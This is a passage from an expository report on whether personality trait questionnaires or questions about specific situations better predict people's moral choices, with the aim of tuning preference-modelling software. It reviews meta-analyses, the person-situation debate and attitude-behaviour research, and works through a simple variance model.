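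Honesty-Humility was again among the best predictors. Across 80 samples and 16,903 people, it correlated at .17 with prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, and at .20 after correction for unreliable measurement. Thielmann and colleagues expect the corrected correlation in a new study to fall anywhere between .08 and .32. Much of this spread comes from the games themselves:

| Decision | Chance to exploit the other player | Corrected correlation with Honesty-Humility |
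|---|---|---|
| Divide money with someone who has no say (dictator game) | Clear | .26 |
| Return part of the money that another player entrusted to you (trust game) | Clear | .22 |
| Contribute to a common good or look after yourself (social dilemmas) | Clear | .18 |
| Entrust money to another player (trust game) | Weaker | .11 |
| Propose a split that the other player can reject (ultimatum game) | Weaker | .09 |
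| Accept or reject a proposed split (ultimatum game) | None | .02 |

Thielmann and colleagues had predicted roughly this order. They argue that a trait affects behavior only when the situation lets people act on it. A greedy person can act on greed when dividing money with a powerless partner, but when someone else has proposed the split, greedy and generous people both profit by accepting it. The type of game accounted for 71% of the differences between the Honesty-Humility correlations. Alice's choice in the shopping mall is closest to the dictator game, because Bob can't make her give up the robot, so her score might be somewhat useful for predicting what she does.

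A trait's name is a poor guide to what the trait predicts. Scales that measure "integrity" correlated at .08 with prosocial behaviour, which Thielmann and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The correlation was almost exactly zero for conscientiousness (31,919 people in total) and .03 for self-control, but .22 for guilt proneness.

The strongest predictor was social value orientation, which is meant to capture how much weight people give to others' outcomes, with a correlation of .26. Researchers usually measure this trait by asking people to divide hypothetical sums between themselves and someone else, which is close to asking about a specific situation. Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge that the task's resemblance to the games probably explains part of the correlation.

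For 28 traits, Thielmann and colleagues could check whether questionnaires predict hypothetical choices better than real ones, by comparing games played for real money with games in which nothing was at stake. The correlations were nearly the same for Honesty-Humility and most other traits. The exceptions were Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which had stronger links with selfish choices when the money was imaginary. People who describe themselves as ruthless apparently also like to make ruthless choices on paper, but differ less from others when real money is at stake. The EXOSOUL questionnaire included both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the outcome it was compared with was self-reported too.

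### Traits and answers to moral dilemmas

Psychologists have also used traits to predict stated choices. This research has traditionally used the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves five. People who choose the sacrifice may care about saving the most lives, may not mind killing, or may prefer acting to doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews 67 studies with 16,532 participants that used a different method, the CNI model, to separate these explanations.

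Each dilemma in the CNI model has four versions. In one example, you run a hospital, and a student there has a contagious virus. A drug would stop it from spreading but would kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it only causes stomach cramps. In the remaining two, the student will die unless you take her out of quarantine, which could spread the virus, and again the virus is either deadly or mild. From the pattern of answers over many dilemmas, usually 24 or 48, researchers estimate three numbers:

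- *C*, sensitivity to consequences: how consistently a person chooses whatever is best overall.
- *N*, sensitivity to norms: how consistently a person refuses to harm the student and agrees to save her, whatever the wider consequences.
- *I*, preference for inaction: how consistently a person declines to act in all four versions.

Some traits predict these patterns quite well. Psychopathy correlates at −.45 with sensitivity to norms, whereas no trait in the economic games correlated more strongly than .26 when all the games were combined. Honesty-Humility goes with greater sensitivity to norms, a result that two preregistered studies repeated when they asked people what they would do. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their predictions and methods in advance.)

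Agreement with statements of principle was a weaker predictor. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far people agree that everyone's well-being counts equally and that harming some people can be justified for the greater good. Anyone who sincerely held both views should choose whatever is best overall, so both should predict *C*. Across six studies, neither did, with correlations of −.07 and .06 that could both be due to chance. Accepting harm for the greater good did correlate at −.44 with sensitivity to norms. People who endorsed it were more willing to break a rule against harm, but their choices were no more sensitive to whether breaking it helped the most people. This makes it harder to predict Alice's choices from the principles she agrees with, as one would have to do with an EPQ score.

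Moral identity, or how central being moral is to someone's self-image, gave more encouraging results. In four online studies with about 720 people, those with a stronger moral identity were more sensitive to both consequences and norms. In the ordinary trolley problem, these two sensitivities favour opposite answers and can cancel out, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that moral identity makes no difference. Gawronski and Ng also cite a meta-analysis that links moral identity to several kinds of moral behaviour, but their own four studies measured only answers to dilemmas.

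Results from one group of people may not carry over to another. In a study of 195 American online workers, openness, a Big Five trait, was associated with higher values of all three numbers, extraversion with sensitivity to consequences, and agreeableness with sensitivity to norms. All of these associations appeared again in a preregistered study of 240 online workers. But in a preregistered study of 250 American students, only the association between agreeableness and sensitivity to norms appeared.

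Gawronski and Ng think the failure was most likely due to less reliable measurement among the students and to students being too similar to one another. For example, a trait that correlates at .30 with some choice in the general population would correlate at about .21 in a group whose trait scores vary only 70% as much. This similarity may well explain the students' results, but it doesn't make the questionnaire any more useful for predicting students' choices. The review also reports correlations with basic personality traits of .18 to .46 in size, a range that excludes the student study.

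The wording of the question may also matter. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave ten dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. After each dilemma, they asked "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice one person to save others (*p* = .048), but no more likely to say that doing so was acceptable (*p* = .945). If that is right, a questionnaire about moral opinions could miss differences in what people say they would do.

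The evidence for such a split is weak. A *p*-value of .048 is only just below the usual threshold of .05, and Tassy and colleagues did not report a test of whether the two effects differed. One effect can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Gawronski and Ng report that psychopathy is linked to weaker sensitivity to norms in judgments as well as in decisions, and their evidence comes from many more people.

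They do find that people in general answer the two questions differently, whatever their traits. When people say what they would do, they are less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act than when they say what is acceptable. Someone who wants to know what Alice would do should therefore ask her that rather than what she thinks is right.

### What a typical effect means for one person

In the cheating studies, the effect is large by research standards but changes few predictions about individuals. About 38 of every 100 people who score one standard deviation below average in Honesty-Humility would lie for the money, compared with 15 of every 100 who score one standard deviation above average. An employer or a tax office that deals with thousands of people could use that difference. But most people in both groups would tell the truth, so that is the best guess about any one of them.

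Heck and colleagues estimated that 92.3% of participants had a less than 50% chance of lying. Some of the others were above 50% partly because they were in a study where lying was common. Based on the trait score alone, the chance of lying passes 50% at about 1.8 standard deviations below average. About 4 in 100 people score that low if scores follow a bell curve. Predicting that everyone will be honest would be right about 74% of the time. Predicting that the lowest-scoring 4% will lie and everyone else will be honest would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point, because only about 56% of those low scorers would lie.

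The Honesty-Humility score is better at ranking people. If one randomly chosen person would lie and another would not, the liar scores lower about two-thirds of the time.

The average effect is smaller for sharing money, but a questionnaire has more room to improve on a simple guess if people divide evenly between generous and selfish. With the uncorrected correlation of .17, predicting that people above the median in Honesty-Humility will be more generous than the typical player, and that people below it will be less generous, would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

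Suppose the software exoskeleton has to guess whether Aurora would make a false report to earn €5 if nobody could check it. Without a questionnaire, it should guess that she would not. Her Honesty-Humility score could make it more or less confident, but would change the guess only if she scored in the lowest 4% of people.

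## How consistent is a person from one moral situation to another?

Honesty-Humility predicts cheating across thousands of people, yet it hardly changes the best guess about Aurora. One possible reason is that people are not very consistent, so someone who would lie for €5 in a laboratory might still hand in a lost wallet. If so, predictions from scenarios would be less reliable too. A psychologist who predicts from a trait score assumes that a person who is generally more honest than others will also be more honest than others in the specific case. If an engineer knows that Alice would let the robot go to an elderly stranger and concludes that she would do the same for someone on crutches, the engineer assumes that she treats the two cases alike. The engineer could avoid this assumption only by asking about the exact case.

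Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which people keep the same rank order on some tendency from one situation to another. It can be high even when the situation has a large effect on behavior. If every pupil cheats more once the teacher leaves, but their ranking from least to most cheating stays the same, consistency is perfect.

### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Mark May of Columbia Teachers' College tested 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. According to Time magazine, 3% cheated even when teachers watched so closely that copying was nearly impossible, and pupils passed notes when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. May and Hugh Hartshorne then ran a much larger study, published between 1928 and 1930, to find out whether children who behaved well or badly in one setting did the same in others.

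*Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (Croom, 2015) describes how Hartshorne and May used 33 tests of honesty, self-control and altruism on 10,865 children, aged 8 to 16, from 23 American communities. They tested the children in the classroom, at home, at play and in athletics. In one kind of honesty test, they secretly recorded pupils' answers and then let the pupils mark their own papers, to see who changed an answer. They also asked teachers and classmates about each child's reputation.

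In Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty, the average correlation between two tests was about .20. If half the children cheat on each of two tests with that correlation, someone who knows whether a child cheated on one can correctly guess whether the child cheated on the other 60% of the time. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is "a function of the situation" and not something inside the child.

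That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. If one general tendency to behave well produced all these correlations and influenced every test equally, it would correlate at √.20, or about .45, with each test. It would explain 20% of the variance in children's scores on each test, and the rest would come from chance and from factors specific to that test. The tendency would therefore be weak but not absent. Later reanalyses, including one by Roger Burton in 1963, found a modest general factor, and Croom cites them as evidence that the children were more consistent than Hartshorne and May had thought.

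Croom also reports that the correlations rose to between .50 and .60 when researchers combined five tests into a battery. But in the passage Croom quotes, the example given, .61 for altruism, is the correlation between children's total helpfulness scores and their reputations, not between two sets of tests. This is still impressive, because five short tests largely agreed with the opinions of people who knew the children, but it doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted from a child's reputation which of the five tests the child would do badly on.

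Teachers and classmates also agreed closely about which children were altruistic (*r* = .81), and Croom takes this as a sign of consistent behaviour. But they all knew the children from school, so they could have agreed just as well if the children had behaved differently at home.

### Mischel's attack and Epstein's reply

In the 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of research on how consistently people behave and concluded that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) gives an example from 1929. Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of how 51 boys behaved in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals, to see whether some were reliably more outgoing than others. The average correlation across situations was about .14.

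Mischel also wrote that correlations between personality tests and behaviour in particular situations usually don't exceed about .30. That limit has held up well. In the pooled cheating studies fifty years later, the correlation between Honesty-Humility and willingness to lie was about −.26.

Many psychologists took the book as an attack on their whole field, and the resulting person-situation debate lasted into the 1980s. Seymour Epstein gave the most widely accepted reply in 1979. He argued that a single act, like a single exam question, is a bad measurement, and that researchers should average over many acts before looking for consistency. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter in a psychology textbook, compares this to students measuring a distance with meter sticks. They lay some sticks too close together and others too far apart, but over a long distance the errors largely cancel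 out.

People's behavior is much more consistent when it is averaged over many situations. If single tests correlate at .20, totals over twenty tests should correlate at about .83 with totals over another twenty. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in everyday life, about 84 per person. Single responses were rarely very consistent from one situation to another, but people's average levels tended to be highly consistent. Some people were also more consistent than others, as those whose responses matched across one pair of situations tended to match across other pairs too.

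Mischel did not dispute that averaging behaviour makes a person's typical conduct easier to predict, but averaging leaves the next single act about as uncertain as before. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averages of behaviour to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it is not enough to predict whether it will rain on Tuesday.

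Whether this matters depends on what the software does. If Aurora lets her exoskeleton handle a hundred requests for small donations a year and cares mainly about the total, it needs to predict her average generosity. If it has to decide whether she would give up her place in a queue to the man in the wheelchair, that average helps much less.

### Stable patterns of difference

Mischel thought that psychologists lost useful information by averaging a person's behavior across situations. Two men might be equally aggressive overall, but one bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those who have power over him, while the other does the reverse. They would get the same trait score, which would mispredict how each of them behaves at work. If each man keeps to his pattern year after year, that pattern is part of his personality and can help predict what he does.

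To find out whether real people have such patterns, Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and a colleague studied children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child reacted in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

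The researchers first expressed each child's behaviour relative to the norm for each situation, because nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then split the observations into two sets, used each set to draw up a profile of the child's behaviour across the five situations, and correlated each child's two profiles. If a child's profiles reflected only chance, the correlation would be zero on average.

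One boy or girl, Child 9, was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly. The correlation between the two profiles was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. Averages for the whole group were lower:

| Behaviour | Stability across all five situations | Stability across the three unpleasant situations |
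|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (could be chance) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (could be chance) |

Mischel and Shoda call these if-then patterns, such as "if an adult warns Child 9, then Child 9 becomes aggressive." A more general name is person-by-situation patterns, because they describe how a particular person varies from one situation to another.

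The camp study is the best evidence that such patterns exist, but it supports them less strongly for moral choices than for temper. Prosocial talk is the behaviour in the table that comes closest to helping or sharing, and its pattern was the least stable. Patterns were also stable only on average, after a very large amount of observation. An app will not be able to observe Aurora for 167 hours before it makes its first suggestion, though it might ask her about five kinds of situation.

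Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed data on 63 college students whose conscientiousness researchers had observed in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who described themselves as consistent were no more consistent from one setting to another than the others. But their if-then patterns were much more stable, with a correlation of nearly .5, against almost zero for the others. The students who called themselves consistent also behaved more steadily over time within one type of situation. So a student who says "I'm always conscientious" may be thinking of always handing in essays on time, and may leave the dormitory kitchen in a mess every week. This is a problem for trait questionnaires because they rely on people's general descriptions of themselves.

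### Traits as distributions

In 2001, William Fleeson proposed another way to reconcile the two sides. Participants in this kind of research report several times a day, for days or weeks, what they are doing and how well a trait describes their behaviour at that moment, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. This gives each person a distribution of scores, which Fleeson treats as the trait. Suppose Alice usually rates herself between 4 and 6 for considerateness but occasionally drops to 2, while someone else ranges from 2 to 5. Their scores overlap on most days, but over a month Alice is clearly the more considerate person.

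In this research, people vary a great deal from hour to hour, but their averages are very stable. Fowers, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*, report correlations over time of .7 to .9 for both ordinary personality traits and virtues. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concludes that Mischel's side was right that traits do not very strongly predict what people do at a given moment, and that Epstein's side was right about long-run trends.

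The figures for virtues should be read with some caution because participants rate themselves. A person who habitually gives herself a 6 for honesty will have a stable average whether or not she tells the truth. Repeated self-ratings reduce memory errors, but participants may still not answer frankly, a problem that also affected the EXOSOUL students.

Laboratory tasks avoid self-ratings. In the 2024 study *How often do you cheat?*, participants had several opportunities to cheat. The paper describes two stable types, people who were honest throughout and people who were dishonest in every task. However, these are the only stable types possible when each act is classed simply as honest or dishonest. The study also found no significant effect of Honesty-Humility on whether or how much people cheated. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled data from nearly 5,000 people, which are stronger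 evidence. The paper suggests that participants may have given flattering answers to the questionnaire, but the research on lie scales offers little evidence that such answers identify people who cheat.

### Are there honest people?

Philosophers took up the dispute because it seemed to threaten virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that treats morality as largely a matter of good character. In 1999, Gilbert Harman argued that there was "no empirical basis for the existence of character traits" because psychologists had looked for them and failed to find them. This is too strong even on the evidence he used, since an average correlation of .20 indicates a small difference between people, and his conclusion requires that there be none.

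John Doris (2002) gives a more careful version in *Character and Consistency*, which distinguishes consistency from stability. Consistency means that an honest person behaves honestly in many different situations, including tempting ones, while stability means that a person behaves the same way whenever much the same situation recurs. Doris accepts that people are stable but denies that they are as consistent as words such as "honest" or "compassionate" suggest. On this view, people have many "local" traits, so someone may reliably help in one situation and reliably fail to help in another that looks very similar. Doris also denies that good traits come in sets, and so would not take a person's honesty as a reason to expect compassion.

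Doris holds that a person with a trait should show it with a probability clearly above chance, though not necessarily every time, and that the evidence should come from situations that put the trait under some strain. By this standard, refusing to use a loophole to raise one's exam grades is weak evidence of honesty, because almost everyone in the EXOSOUL pilot refused.

Doris says the safest prediction is usually that a person will do what most people do in that situation. This is the same as the baseline of always guessing the majority answer, so it is least useful when people are evenly divided.

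Defenders of character have replied that single acts are the wrong test. Of the studies the sceptics mainly rely on, only Hartshorne and May's followed the same people through different situations. The other three are experiments that observed each person once. In one of them, by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students walking to another building to give a talk passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Experiments like this can show that circumstances change how many people help, but not whether those who walked past would also have walked past someone else in another place.

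Croom adds that their subjects were children, and that Aristotle thought virtue takes years of training. This is a fair reading of Aristotle, but age can't be the whole explanation, because Mischel found that college students' conscientiousness also varied greatly across settings.

Another reply is that behaviour which looks inconsistent to a researcher may be consistent from the person's point of view. A child who would never take money from a classmate's bag may keep a coin found on the floor because she thinks lost money belongs to whoever finds it. Virtue may even require such distinctions. Fowers and colleagues give the example of a present, which is kind on one occasion and out of place on another, so a generous person must judge when to give one. Mischel and Shoda similarly argue that situations resemble each other for a person when they have the same meaning for that person.

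This reply is probably right about some of the inconsistency. But it can be used to explain away any inconsistency, because a defender of character can always suppose afterward that the person saw the situation differently. Doris makes a similar complaint about psychologists who say that contrary habits do not disprove a trait. A person's own reading of a situation helps with prediction only if somebody can learn it beforehand. Questions about specific situations have an advantage here, since researchers can ask people why they chose as they did, as the EXOSOUL team tried to do.

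Philosophers asking whether people have virtues also set a higher standard than engineers trying to predict choices. Miller (2023) notes that a trait counts as honesty only if it leads a person to refrain reliably from cheating. A tendency that explains 20% of the differences on a test falls well short of that, so Doris may be right that few people have the virtue of honesty. But even a weak tendency can improve software's predictions of Aurora's choices, whether or not she is virtuous.

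### Do people stay utilitarian?

Most of this evidence concerns behaviour, but preference profiles usually start from stated choices, which seem to be more consistent. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, studied dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which the utilitarian answer is to sacrifice one person to save several. Small changes to such dilemmas are known to affect how many people accept the sacrifice, which had led some psychologists to doubt that people apply any lasting principle.

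In Helzer and colleagues' first study, 122 adults answered the same dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart, and their average answers correlated at .66. Two further studies, with 130 and 327 adults, tested consistency across situations. Each participant made 32 judgments in eight contexts known to make people more or less utilitarian. The contexts changed the answers, but participants largely kept their rank order. When the researchers averaged the judgments, consistency was nearly perfect.

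The last result owes much to averaging. Averaging thirty-two judgments on one theme gives a reliable score, just as averaging twenty honesty tests would. A person's average may therefore predict her average on other dilemmas of this kind very well, but still leave considerable doubt about her answer to any one of them. The dilemmas are also much more alike than a post office queue and a private orchard, since they all involve weighing harm against a greater benefit.

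It also isn't clear what the participants were consistent in. As research with the CNI model showed, one person may accept a sacrifice because it saves more lives, and another because he minds less about breaking a rule against harm. Both would count as consistent utilitarians here. They would choose differently in a case where breaking the rule brought no benefit, and a single utilitarianism score could not predict which of them would refuse.

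### What each method needs

The evidence looks contradictory only if "consistent" means the same thing throughout. A trait score and a set of answered scenarios need different kinds of consistency, depending on what someone wants to predict:

| Prediction | What must stay the same | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a trait score to average conduct | The person's average over many occasions | Strong, though much of it comes from self-ratings |
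| From a trait score to one choice | The person's rank order in each situation | Weak for behaviour, with correlations of about .20 between single tests |
| From a scenario to the same kind of situation | The person's behaviour when the situation recurs | Good for students' conscientiousness; accepted even by Doris |
| From several scenarios to a new situation | The person's pattern, and the features that make situations alike for that person | Moderate for aggression, weak for prosocial talk |

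Scenarios are more useful for predicting everyday choices than the low correlations suggest. Doris points out that people seem consistent partly because they repeatedly face the same few situations. Aurora faces the same thermostat and ad blocker decisions every week, so one well-chosen question about each might predict those decisions for a long time, even without a general trait behind them.

New situations are harder to predict, because the software has to match each one to an earlier situation it resembles. Suppose Alice has answered ten questions about strangers who need the robot, and the software has sorted her answers by the stranger's age and health. If her choices depend instead on whether her own child is upset, the software will predict them incorrectly even if she is perfectly consistent.

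## When should general questions win, and when should specific ones?

If an elderly stranger stops the mall robot, what Alice says she would do for an elderly stranger is the best predictor of her choice. If a lost tourist stops it, that answer is less useful, and a general question about how much she cares for other people might predict her choice just as well. In the 1970s, social psychologists worked out when to expect each result while trying to explain why attitudes (how favourably people feel about something) seemed to predict so little of what people do.

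An early attempt to predict cheating from students' attitudes failed. In 1937, Corey measured college students' attitudes towards cheating with a highly reliable scale, then let them mark their own tests. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, give the correlation between attitude and actual cheating as .02. In 1969, Wicker reviewed 42 studies of attitudes and behaviour. The correlations averaged about .15 and rarely exceeded .30, the limit Mischel had suggested for personality tests a year earlier.

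### The principle of compatibility

In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued that attitudes predict behaviour well only when researchers measure both at the same level of detail. Many earlier researchers had asked about something broad, such as religion, and then observed one narrow act, such as a donation. Any act has four elements: an action, a target, a context and a time. According to the principle of compatibility, a measure predicts behaviour best when the measure and the behaviour are equally specific on each element.

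In Alice's case, the action is giving up the robot, the target is an elderly stranger, the context is a trip to the bathroom with her child, and the time is this afternoon. The EPQ statement about harming an innocent person specifies almost none of these, while an engineer's question can specify all of them except perhaps the time.

Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, tested the principle on 244 married women in an American city, whom they followed for two years. They asked each woman about her attitude to birth control in four ways, from general to exact, and later checked whether she had used the pill during the two years. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, give all four correlations:

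| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control | .083 | 0.7% |
| Birth control pills | .323 | 10% |
| Using birth control pills | .525 | 28% |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .572 | 33% |

The general question about birth control barely predicted whether a woman used the pill, because she could approve of birth control but use another method or want a child. Most of the improvement in prediction came from naming the pill and then the act of using it. Specifying the period added little. So an engineer may not need to ask about every detail of Alice's afternoon, as long as the question covers the details that matter to her.

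The women's intentions predicted use better still, with a correlation of .68, according to the review *Toward person-centred measures of contraceptive demand*. This is encouraging for situation-level elicitation, which also asks about intentions. But some of the women were presumably on the pill already, so the exact questions may have worked partly by measuring an existing habit. Davidson and Jaccard also found that answers to the exact questions predicted use less well after two years than after one, and less well for women whose attitudes had changed during the first year.

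*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) reports broader support for the principle. Across the studies in the 1977 review, how closely attitude measures matched the behaviour correlated at .83 with how well they predicted it. The reviewers were testing their own idea, so a later meta-analysis by Kraus is more convincing. It covered eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant. Attitudes towards the act itself correlated at .54 with a single act, while general attitudes correlated at .13.

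Still, a poor match between scale and behaviour probably doesn't explain all of Corey's result. Both were about cheating, even if the scale didn't ask about the particular test. A correlation of .02 is very low for such a small mismatch. Some students may have been unwilling to admit that they saw nothing wrong with cheating.

### When the general question does better

The principle also implies that a general question should predict general conduct. The psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in 1931 that two people can feel equally favourable towards something and show it in completely different ways. For example, one churchgoer might give money while another organises the picnic. Since they feel the same about the church, predicting their donations from their attitude would be wrong for at least one of them, but their attitude could still predict how much each does for the church overall.

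Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town. Over the next eight months, they gave the residents chances to do something for the environment. The attitude score had an average correlation of .29 with each single act, but a correlation of .62 with an index that combined the acts. With only 44 people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .40 to .77.

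In a 1974 study of religion by Fishbein and Ajzen, general attitudes usually predicted single religious behaviours poorly but correlated at .61 to .71 with an index of 100 such behaviours. These figures come from self-reports, whereas Weigel and Newman gave people real opportunities to act.

### A model of one choice

The principle says which kind of question should do better but not by how much. A simple model can give a rough idea. Suppose someone scores each choice from selfish to generous, and the score is a sum of four parts:

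$$\text{choice} = \text{situation average} + \text{general tendency} + \text{pattern} + \text{noise}$$

The situation average is what people typically do in a given situation. For example, most would give way more readily to someone in a wheelchair than to a healthy teenager. Alice's general tendency is how much more generous she is than others across all situations. Her person-by-situation pattern consists of her own exceptions, such as giving way easily to old people but hardly ever when her child is crying. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as how tired she is.

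Simpler models leave out the pattern in how a person responds to particular situations. *How many days are needed?*, a paper on measuring physical activity with wearable devices, treats each measurement as a person's true value plus a random deviation. In such a model, Alice's reluctance when her child is crying would count as noise, even if she reacted the same way every time.

The situation average is the same for everybody, so it doesn't affect correlations between people. Suppose the other three parts are independent and their variances add up to 1, with .20 for the general tendency, .30 for the pattern and .50 for noise. These numbers are hypothetical, although the .20 matches the average correlation between pairs of Hartshorne and May's honesty tests.

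Suppose also that a trait scale has a reliability of .70 and that its true score (the score without measurement error) correlates at .60 with the general tendency. The actual score correlates at √.70, or .84, with the true score, so it correlates at .60 × .84 = .50 with the general tendency.

Every result below follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here, the covariance is the variance of the parts the two scores have in common.

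**The same situation again.** Alice answers a question about an elderly stranger, and later an elderly stranger turns up. Her answer and her later choice share her tendency and her pattern for that situation, but not the noise:

$$r_{\text{one question}} = \frac{.20 + .30}{\sqrt{1 \times 1}} = .50$$

The trait scale is connected to her choice only through the general tendency, which correlates at √.20, or .45, with any single choice. Multiplying the two links gives the scale's correlation:

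$$r_{\text{trait scale}} = .50 \times .45 = .22$$

If the one new situation involves a lost tourist instead, Alice's pattern for elderly strangers no longer helps predict her choice. Her earlier answer and her new choice share only her general tendency, so their correlation falls to .20. The trait scale's correlation stays at .22 because it never depended on that pattern.

With thirteen questions about thirteen other situations, the patterns and the noise partly cancel out. The average of the answers keeps the full .20 for the tendency, but the remaining .80 shrinks to .80/13 = .062, for a total variance of .262:

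$$r_{\text{thirteen questions}} = \frac{.20}{\sqrt{.262 \times 1}} = .39$$

**The average of twenty new situations.** Now the outcome is an average too, with a variance of .20 + .80/20 = .24. All three measures do better:

$$r_{\text{one question}} = \frac{.20}{\sqrt{1 \times .24}} = .41$$

$$r_{\text{trait scale}} = .50 \times \sqrt{\frac{.20}{.24}} = .46$$

$$r_{\text{thirteen questions}} = \frac{.20}{\sqrt{.262 \times .24}} = .80$$

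The single question predicts conduct in its own situation much better than the trait scale does, and conduct in other situations slightly worse, much as the principle of compatibility implies. But thirteen specific questions together predict even general conduct better than the trait scale. In this model, how general a measure is depends more on the range of situations behind it than on its wording. When Alice agrees that she cares about others, she is averaging over the past occasions she happens to remember, and her answer is partly shaped by how she likes to see herself. If she answers thirteen separate questions, software can do the averaging.

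Averaging is a mistake when the software already has Alice's answer about the same kind of situation. Suppose the elderly stranger was one of the thirteen situations. The average of all thirteen answers would correlate .44 with her choice about the next elderly stranger, compared with .50 for the one relevant answer, because the other twelve dilute it. Weighting the relevant answer more heavily than the other twelve would raise the correlation to .54.

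### How the ranking changes

The trait scale's small lead over a single question depends on the assumed numbers, so the table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. The trait scale has only one column because it predicts choices equally well in old and new situations.

| Assumption | One question, same situation | One question, new situation | Trait scale, either | Thirteen questions, new situation |
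|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | .50 | .20 | .22 | .39 |
| True trait score correlates at .50 with the tendency | .50 | .20 | .19 | .39 |
| True trait score correlates at .90 with the tendency | .50 | .20 | .34 | .39 |
| Larger pattern, less noise (.20, .50, .30) | .70 | .20 | .22 | .39 |
| Larger pattern, weaker tendency (.10, .40, .50) | .50 | .10 | .16 | .24 |

Another way to compare them is to count how many questions about random situations would measure the general tendency as well as the trait scale does. In the original example, it takes about one and a third questions. It would take about five if the true trait score correlated at .90 with the tendency, and about nine if the correlation were perfect. A scale with a reliability of .70 therefore can't measure the tendency as well as thirteen questions do here, even if the trait matches the tendency perfectly.

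The effect of a larger situation-specific pattern depends on what it replaces. If it replaces noise, prediction from the exact question improves from .50 to .70, and the other predictions stay the same because a pattern for one situation doesn't help predict another. If it replaces part of the general tendency, every prediction about a new situation gets worse. The trait scale then loses less accuracy than the single question does, and predicts about as well as three questions combined.

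In real data, the sizes of these parts seem to vary a lot from one tendency to another. In *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system*, raters watched parents and teenagers interact in several situations. Scores for dominance had a reliability of .94 within a situation and .93 when generalised to others, so one situation was enough to tell who was dominant. For warmth, which is closer to what Alice's robot needs to know about, reliability fell from .85 to .58.

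The general tendency can also be much weaker than the model assumes. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* asks people how regularly they do each of 80 things and averages the answers into one score, which had a reliability of .74 to .82 in three studies. With 80 answers, that reliability implies that any two of them correlate at only about .03 to .05 on average. If the general tendency were that weak, thirteen questions would predict a new situation with a correlation of about .12 and the trait scale with one of about .10, so neither would be much use. Helping may be one of the harder things to predict. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Attitude Formation And Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 501 studies found that attitudes correlated at .68 with observed political participation but at only .20 with observed altruism.

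### Breadth or precision

Few users will answer questions for long, so a designer has to decide how to use a fixed number of them. Asking about many situations gives breadth. Asking about the same situation several times gives precision, because the noise in the answers averages out. With the original variances, twelve questions could go as follows:

| Use of twelve questions | Correlation for a situation asked about | Correlation for a new situation |
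|---|---|---|
| Twelve situations, once each | .50 | .39 |
| Four situations, three times each | .61 | .36 |
| One situation, twelve times | .68 | .27 |

The middle column uses only the answers about the situation in question, and the last column uses the average of all twelve. Moving from twelve situations to four improves predictions for those four from .50 to .61 but worsens them for the eight dropped situations from .50 to .36. Narrowing the questions is worthwhile only if the four come up much more often than the rest. For Aurora's software exoskeleton, the thermostat and the ad blocker might meet this condition. A robot in a mall, which meets strangers all day, would probably do better with questions about a wide range of situations.

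Even if Alice answered the same question a thousand times, her next real choice would still be noisy, so the correlation could not exceed √.50, or .71. The table also overstates the benefit of repetition, because it assumes that each answer has independent noise. Someone who sees the same question three times in ten minutes will mostly remember what she said. The designer would have to spread the repeats over weeks or vary the wording, though new wording could describe a slightly different situation.

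The statements in a trait scale cover a very wide range of situations but describe none of them precisely. This makes the scale a reasonable first step when a designer has no idea which choices will come up, but a poor one when the choices are few and known.

### What the model leaves out

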